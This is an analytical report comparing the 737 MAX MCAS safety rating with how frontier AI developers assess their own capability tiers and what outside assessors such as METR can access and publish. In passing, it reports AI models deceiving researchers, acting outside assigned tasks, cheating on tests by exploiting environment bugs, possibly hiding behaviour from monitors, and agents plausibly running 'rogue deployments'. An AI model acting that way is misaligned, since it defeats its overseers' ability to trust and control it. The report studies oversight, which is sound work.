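The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when it flew at a steep angle to the airflow. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines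 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that Boeing rated an uncommanded activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". This class covers failures that may reduce control or increase the crew's workload, and it ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Boeing based the rating partly on simulator tests in which pilots experienced the stabiliser moving as MCAS would move it. The tests did not reproduce the sensor failure that could cause the movement, so the pilots did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same failure would produce.

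The rating also depended on how quickly pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities, sets out the calculation. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, while MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second:

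0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

A pilot could easily overcome a movement of that size, but on the Lion Air flight the first movement lasted ten seconds, two and a half times as long. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and it cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer to react.

For flight conditions that the aircraft would rarely be in, Boeing rated the same kind of failure "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. Here Boeing counted the rarity of the conditions, which it put at one in a thousand, towards the target:

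0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

The system itself then had to achieve only one in ten thousand. The panel considered this a non-standard use of the figure, which it thought was meant for choosing flight tests.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, extended it to lower speeds, and kept the "major" rating after another round of simulator tests. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a newspaper account of a report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, describes a revised assessment in which Boeing concluded that the event would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. It also describes an earlier analysis in which Boeing called the failure of an angle sensor potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was so unlikely. Boeing treated the earlier analysis as an internal document and did not send it to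 the FAA.

### Who checked the rating

The FAA certifies aircraft, but US law allows it to delegate part of the work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 people held this authority, and its engineers could determine on the FAA's behalf that a design complied with the rules. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself and later delegated it to the Boeing unit. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA handed over final approval of MCAS late in the process, and that FAA certification engineers reviewed the software in detail only after the Lion Air crash.

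The "major" rating directly affected the design. In the process that the NTSB describes, a hazard's class determines the requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing had to show only that MCAS met those for a major hazard. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that neither Boeing nor the FAA called for key redundancies because Boeing did not expect a failure to be catastrophic. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS lacked the sensor comparison and authority limits that would have contained the effects of a failure.

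The rating's effect on the FAA's scrutiny is harder to establish. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says that MCAS was "not an area of emphasis" because Boeing had presented it as a modification of the existing speed trim system, with limited range and use. ISO 26262 requires an I3 review of a similar judgement in the impact analysis. The Joint Authorities panel could not tell how anyone chose which items to present to the FAA's Boeing office. The link between a low rating and a weak check was thus less direct than in the steering example, where a table removes the reviews automatically.

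### What the inquiries concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review focused more on the FAA, whose limited awareness of MCAS and limited involvement left it unable to assess Boeing's work independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to settle questions within their unit before approaching the FAA's specialists.

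The Department of Transportation OIG's audit of the 737 MAX's original certification, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the process had limitations, and the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its staff were adequately independent. Another official panel wanted some changes but considered the process effective and opposed dismantling delegation, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

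When the FAA recertified the aircraft in 2020, it nevertheless took back some of the work and made the compliance findings for the design changes itself, according to HSToday.

MCAS is an example of a classification error that weakened later safeguards. The FAA had the power to review the safety documents itself and at first intended to, but it then gave the review to people who worked for the manufacturer, so a missing independence rule does not fully explain the case.

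An independent reviewer would also have needed better information. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left out important assumptions and came too late to influence the design. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes the FAA's finding, from a re-examination after the first crash, that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how MCAS worked from Boeing's safety assessment. The assessment was also out of date, because Boeing had not revised it to match later versions of the software. An I3 reviewer with the same documents might well have approved the rating.

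Better documents might not have been enough either. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, so a reviewer who applied that guidance could have accepted the four-second assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. No one can test this, but it is plausible, particularly if the FAA had seen the analysis with the ten-second limit.

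### Separating the check from the rating

Two of the panel's recommendations address the circularity directly, because under them a low rating would no longer be a reason to look less closely. The first is that manufacturers should highlight and describe any functional change as early as possible, "regardless of the preliminary functional hazard classification". The second is that the FAA should re-examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, in case it is potentially catastrophic.

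IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 apply the same idea to the assessor. Under IEC 61508, the choice of assessor depends on consequence categories rather than the estimated frequency of demands, although the company still judges the consequences. ISO 26262's rule is simpler and stronger because it requires I3 independence even if the analysts conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The level of independence required to check a classification should not depend on the classification itself, whether it is an ASIL, the severity of an aircraft failure or an AI developer's tier determination.

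## How frontier developers decide their own capability tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use a frontier safety framework to decide a model's capability tier, for example when a new model answers laboratory questions about dangerous pathogens better than any earlier model. The three processes are broadly similar, but they differ in who gives advice, who makes the final decision and when an outsider has to see the evidence.

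### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and deploy such a weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

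Neither threshold comes with a fixed test. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve them. For the pathogen model, Anthropic's own experts would choose the tests, run them (sometimes with outside help) and interpret the results. They also draft the company's risk reports, which come out every three to six months and cover all its public models. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

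Other staff look for gaps and weak methods in the draft report, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the internal comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of implementing the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect members of its board.

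The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. This rule applies whatever tier the model is in.

The chief executive and the RSO also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

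Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to less than it used to when a model reaches a capability threshold. Its policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At the higher weapons threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends security and safeguards that would defeat even well-resourced attackers. Its own plan is to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, and to share the most worrying scenarios with policymakers.

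### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a companion document on legal requirements. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk it tracks. For biological and chemical risk, a model would reach High if it gave novices meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It would reach Critical if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

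OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests and follow up with slower investigations where necessary. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leadership appoints. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more evidence, and later reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision on release and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework also go through the advisory group to the leadership.

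Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

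### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, and the new version added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that starts with early-warning evaluations, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. Staff then assess the model's capabilities and risks more broadly, and the company explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold.

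Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, named three internal councils that could review and approve the company's response to an alert. It allowed general release only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, that section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

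The three procedures compare as follows:

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and changing thresholds | CEO and RSO propose, board approves after consulting the Trust | Advisory group reviews, leadership decides | The company itself |
| Choosing and running tests | Internal experts, sometimes with outsiders | Internal staff, sometimes with outsiders | Internal staff, sometimes with outsiders |
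| Interpreting results | Internal experts | Internal staff and the advisory group | Internal staff |
| Advising | Other employees and usually some outsiders | Advisory group | Internal reviewers |
| Deciding | CEO and RSO | CEO or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
| Compulsory outside review | At one threshold, under a further condition | None, though the company may seek it | Where "required or appropriate" |

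Most of the other developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* follow a similar pattern, but xAI's August 2025 policy instead set numerical limits for a finished system. For example, the system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of prohibited questions and be dishonest less than half the time on a public honesty test. These limits are closer to a SIL's permitted failure rate than to a capability tier, since they apply to the model with its safeguards on. An outsider with access could repeat the measurement, although xAI chose both the tests and the limits.

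### Advisory groups, boards and dissent channels

Members of OpenAI's advisory group could count as independent persons under IEC 61508 if they had not built or tested the model. They would not meet I3, ISO 26262's highest grade of independence, because OpenAI's leadership appoints them and can reject their advice.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has the authority that OpenAI's advisers lack, but is less separate from the work. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, receives reports of violations, and approves deployments with the chief executive. An assessor in the IEC sense would have to examine the RSO's decisions, so the RSO could not be that assessor.

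The councils Google named in 2025 were closer to an independent department. They were separate from the teams training the models, and Google required approval at that level before release. But they were also part of the management of a company that wanted to release those models.

Boards have more power over executives than any of these bodies, and OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. However, directors normally depend on executives for their information, and Anthropic's directors usually learn about a decision after the executives have made it. A board can hold management to account, but it cannot replace a department that examines the evidence itself.

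Anthropic also has a formal channel for dissent. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose a recipient other than the RSO. If a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to protect people who report and gives the board quarterly updates. It also shares each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. But a report leads to an investigation and does not delay a release. The channel is for breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks colleagues followed every step and still chose the wrong tier may have no breach to report.

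Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a more unusual internal check, a review by Claude, the company's own model, of part of the risk assessment. Claude may well notice errors that people miss, but it is one of the products being assessed.

### Whether higher tiers bring more independent review

At OpenAI, the same people make the decisions at both the High and Critical tiers. Under its framework, the company may ask outsiders to test safeguards, particularly for models above the High threshold, but is not required to.

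Anthropic comes closest to a graded independence rule, with a single step. At least one external reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice. The weapons thresholds do not trigger this requirement, so the pathogen model could pass both of them without a compulsory outside review.

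The trigger also depends on Anthropic's own conclusion that a model has crossed the threshold, which is the same circularity that ISO 26262 avoids by requiring an I3 review of every hazard analysis. The conclusion takes a great deal of judgement. A model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Otherwise the pace of AI progress has to double, and automation has to be a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold:

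one year at the baseline pace: 3 × 3 = 9

two years at the baseline pace: 9 × 9 = 81

Progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold improvement. Applying this test requires estimating how fast the field would have moved without help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

On 9 November 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met this threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

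Both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. But they make the review rule awkward to apply. The rule covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and on a literal reading the company has crossed it while its newest released model has not. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promises external review of its risk reports once it meets the threshold, so external review may happen anyway. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it was already plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold.

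### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, when version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Earlier models had needed only ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, as well as filters and other measures against the model's use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

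Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep a model at ASL-2 only if it could make a positive case that the model was far enough from the ASL-3 threshold, and for Opus 4 it could not. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. For the first time, Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 while it continued to investigate whether it had. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that it was.

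Uncertainty thus led to stronger safeguards. In the previous section's steering example, by contrast, analysts who lacked good evidence assumed that drivers would cope, which lowered the rating. Anthropic's rule worked without an independent assessor because doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards, although the company's own experts still had to admit that they were unsure.

The decision let Anthropic launch the model, so it does not show that the company would have given up a release. Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the launch. The standard's scope had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic said the main danger was many users getting round the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a trick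 that worked on the public model than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it about a standard it would soon have to meet.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

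*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in those tests, the model did not follow instructions properly, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to work much better than its predecessor without human help, and had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from The New York Times.

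The problem was the model's behavior, not its capability, so this was not strictly a tier determination. It is still good evidence about self-assessment, because OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and the company acted on an unwelcome result. It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up by doing so. It had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost a month or two with one product. A company with no other recent model to sell would face a harder choice.

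### The case for self-assessment

Developers know their models better than anyone else. They can test versions without safeguards, they know how they trained the model, and they can change a test as soon as it stops being informative. This is a strong reason to let them run the tests, but a weaker one to let them decide the tier. IEC 61508 gives assessors a right of access, which lets them use the makers' knowledge while staying independent of them. Developers also make mistakes with methods they know well. Anthropic (2026), to its credit, found and disclosed on its policy updates page that some evaluations in the first year lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

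Independent assessment could also delay releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two related models in September 2026 alone. Anthropic gives its external reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, and waiting that long before each launch would disrupt a schedule like OpenAI's. An assessor could avoid much of the delay by starting work during development, as clause 8 of IEC 61508 allows. Developers also set their own schedules, and since they can cancel a release, they can presumably postpone one.

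Sharing risk reports with outside assessors also raises security concerns, since each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Details of dangerous capabilities could help weapon makers, and details of training could help competitors. For this reason, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing in July 2026 that all staff with regular clearance could read fully unredacted risk reports. It still shares them with at least 200 people, so adding a few carefully vetted outsiders would not increase the risk much.

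Perhaps the best argument is that developers have acted against their commercial interests. Besides the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it sometimes makes substantial sacrifices, though he considers its safety culture inadequate.

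The public record is skewed toward restraint, however, because companies announce the releases they cancel, while outsiders seldom hear about an employee who argued for cancelling one and lost. Restraint also depends on who is in charge and how much money is at stake. In the same essay, Amodei calls for legislation requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, and for evaluators embedded in the companies. He evidently does not think voluntary self-assessment is enough for the industry, though he may trust his own company more than its rivals.

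### The case against self-assessment

A developer that puts its model in a higher tier may have to delay a release or spend more on safeguards, and the people who decide often own shares in the company. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public on 19 November 2026. The day before, more than 1,000 people had signed a statement about the company's risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led the statement.

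Defenders of self-assessment can reply that a catastrophe would ruin the developer too, and that misleading investors is legally risky. Nine days before the share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated research threshold, which does not look like an attempt to hide a risk. But investors could take the announcement as good news, since it implied that the company's research was speeding up. Commercial pressure may therefore sometimes push developers towards a higher tier. That makes the conflict of interest less predictable and gives outsiders no more reason to trust the result.

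Developers can also rewrite the thresholds that bind them. Anthropic introduced its threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant one, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy. It redefined the threshold in April and revised it again in July, specifying that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

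The February rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argued that the world may end up less safe if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar.

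Thresholds for a new technology need revising, and some revisions have strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review. Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes, so outsiders can at least see them. Engineering standards change too, but a carmaker cannot redefine ASIL D halfway through developing a brake system. A developer could meet much of this objection by judging each model against the thresholds in force when testing began and having someone outside the company evaluate its reasons for any later change.

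OpenAI was free to drop political manipulation from its own risk policy, but outside legal requirements appear to have brought the category back. In April 2025 the company stopped handling this risk through its Preparedness Framework and relied on its terms of service and monitoring instead. In May 2026 it included a risk tier for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to explain how its practices fit new requirements in California and the European Union.

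## What outside assessors of frontier models can see, publish and decide

Frontier developers also bring in outside assessors, people or bodies they do not employ, to examine their models, practices or safety claims. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supported independent testing of early model versions since GPT-4. What an assessor can achieve depends on who chose it, what it can see, who pays it, who can edit or delay its report, and whether its finding can change a capability tier or stop a release. Six recent arrangements show the range:

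- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.
- From March to May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were not close to automating research.
- In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, done before deployment.
- In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff.
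- In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the outside testers OpenAI named when the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers about their safety practices.

### What developers ask outsiders to do

Developers use outsiders for several kinds of work, only some of which resembles a functional safety assessment. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three functions. In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole argument. In robustness assessment, they apply their own methods, which may include attacks on the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide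 expertise or labour that the developer lacks.

Holistic review, one of the Forum's types of confirmation, is the closest match to IEC 61508. The reviewer follows the reasoning from test results to the safety conclusion and looks for unstated assumptions, much as an assessor of a reactor's shutdown function should question the specification as well as the valve.

The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, whereas clause 8 of IEC 61508 gives them access to everyone involved and to all relevant information. The Forum wants to protect valuable model weights and training data, which a careless assessor could leak. But if the developer decides what information is necessary, it also controls which questions the assessor can answer.

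### Who chooses and pays the assessors

In all six cases, the developer either picked the assessor or agreed to let it in. METR took the most initiative of the assessors, designing the Frontier Risk Report pilot itself, but the four companies took part voluntarily. Transluce, a research nonprofit, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI must approve each member of its team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It is reasonable for a company to run security checks on visitors to its offices, but it is less clear that it should judge its own assessors' conflicts of interest.

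OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some decline payment, including Transluce, which takes no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially. The UK institute is part of the government, so it does not depend on developers' fees.

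METR does not seem to need developers' money. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still depends on developers for access and acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with them. An assessor may therefore hesitate to offend a company even when it can refuse the company's money.

### What assessors can see

OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

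METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
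| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR thus formed its own opinion on the tier, but some of its evidence came from the company whose tier determination was at issue.

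METR also said that this type of testing could not show whether a model was learning to hide bad behaviour from its developer's monitoring. To find out, an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR had come closer to such access for the Frontier Risk Report, when each company let it use the company's most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how the company used and monitored AI. Because METR examined companies rather than single products, it could study models the public had never used.

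The October arrangement at Anthropic goes further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators have company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic wants to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also uses the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

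In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI announced in November are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors.
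- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study some of OpenAI's alignment tests, using a handful of models. It says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

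NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

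OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The arrangement still gives assessors much less access than clause 8 requires. An employee who believes a test missed something may not want to raise it through a channel the company controls.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and approves of the organisations OpenAI picked, but says the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

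### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It focused on AI research, which it understood best and treated as an early indicator for other fields. The company reasoned that if Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the wider risk was very low.

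By then, Anthropic's models were scoring too high on most of the company's autonomy tests for the results to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five participants initially gave a different answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

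METR officially began its review on 6 March. Anthropic showed METR an internal review of the report, the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations and some results from monitoring the pace of its research. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluator agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It had four significant objections to the reasoning:

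- The survey was too coarse. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely", yet few people would call a 45% chance very low.
- People may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work. METR had run controlled trials on AI and programmers' productivity, and these made it sceptical of such surveys.
- AI could be dangerous before it automated research completely. If it ran all the experiments while people only set the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.
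- Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before dangerous research in other fields, such as biology.

METR also had minor objections. The sample was small, and the survey's title and wording may have biased employees towards answers that ruled the capability out. Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and they might have felt pressure to give a more reassuring answer in conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had read only summaries of the conversations.

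METR accepted the conclusion because it had tested the model itself and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. The evidence from public use was available to METR in April, but not to Anthropic in February, when it had to decide whether to release the model.

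On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original covered the report as it then stood, and the updated version took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make:

| | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 5 | 4 |
| Minor issues | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic's summary of the survey | Counts a missing answer as a "no" | Acceptable once corrected |
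| Anthropic's conclusion | Probably right, but the report does not establish it | The same |

The missing answer belonged to one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted. That person never directly said that the chance was below 50%, and Anthropic told METR that the person was "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. In the minor issue that METR dropped, Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements in the survey question, which slightly overstated the result.

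METR published both versions on 8 May and recommended the original. During an earlier review in 2025, both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions, as METR explained at the time. Publishing both versions lets readers see which errors the assessor found before the company corrected them.

The review led to a more accurate account of the evidence but did not test whether METR could change a tier. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so Anthropic never had to respond to an unfavourable verdict. The review came out about three months after Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. A functional safety assessor, by contrast, must carry out at least one assessment before the hazards are present.

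### Who can edit or delay a report

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This made the veto less useful, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

None of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could veto its publication, but each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. METR sent them all a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Until a company had approved some of its information for publication, it could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. METR said these terms led it to push back on relatively few redactions, avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes leave out an unflattering claim that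 was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

Three months later, METR worked under stricter terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR informally understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

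Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models, and any work an assessor bases on them, as confidential. If an assessor under those terms found a serious flaw in a model and OpenAI then cancelled the model's release, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the assessor would need OpenAI's permission to describe the flaw.

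Transluce's agreement has a similar gap, because it bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR studied internal agents in its pilot because unreleased models can be dangerous too. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make these deployments very robust.

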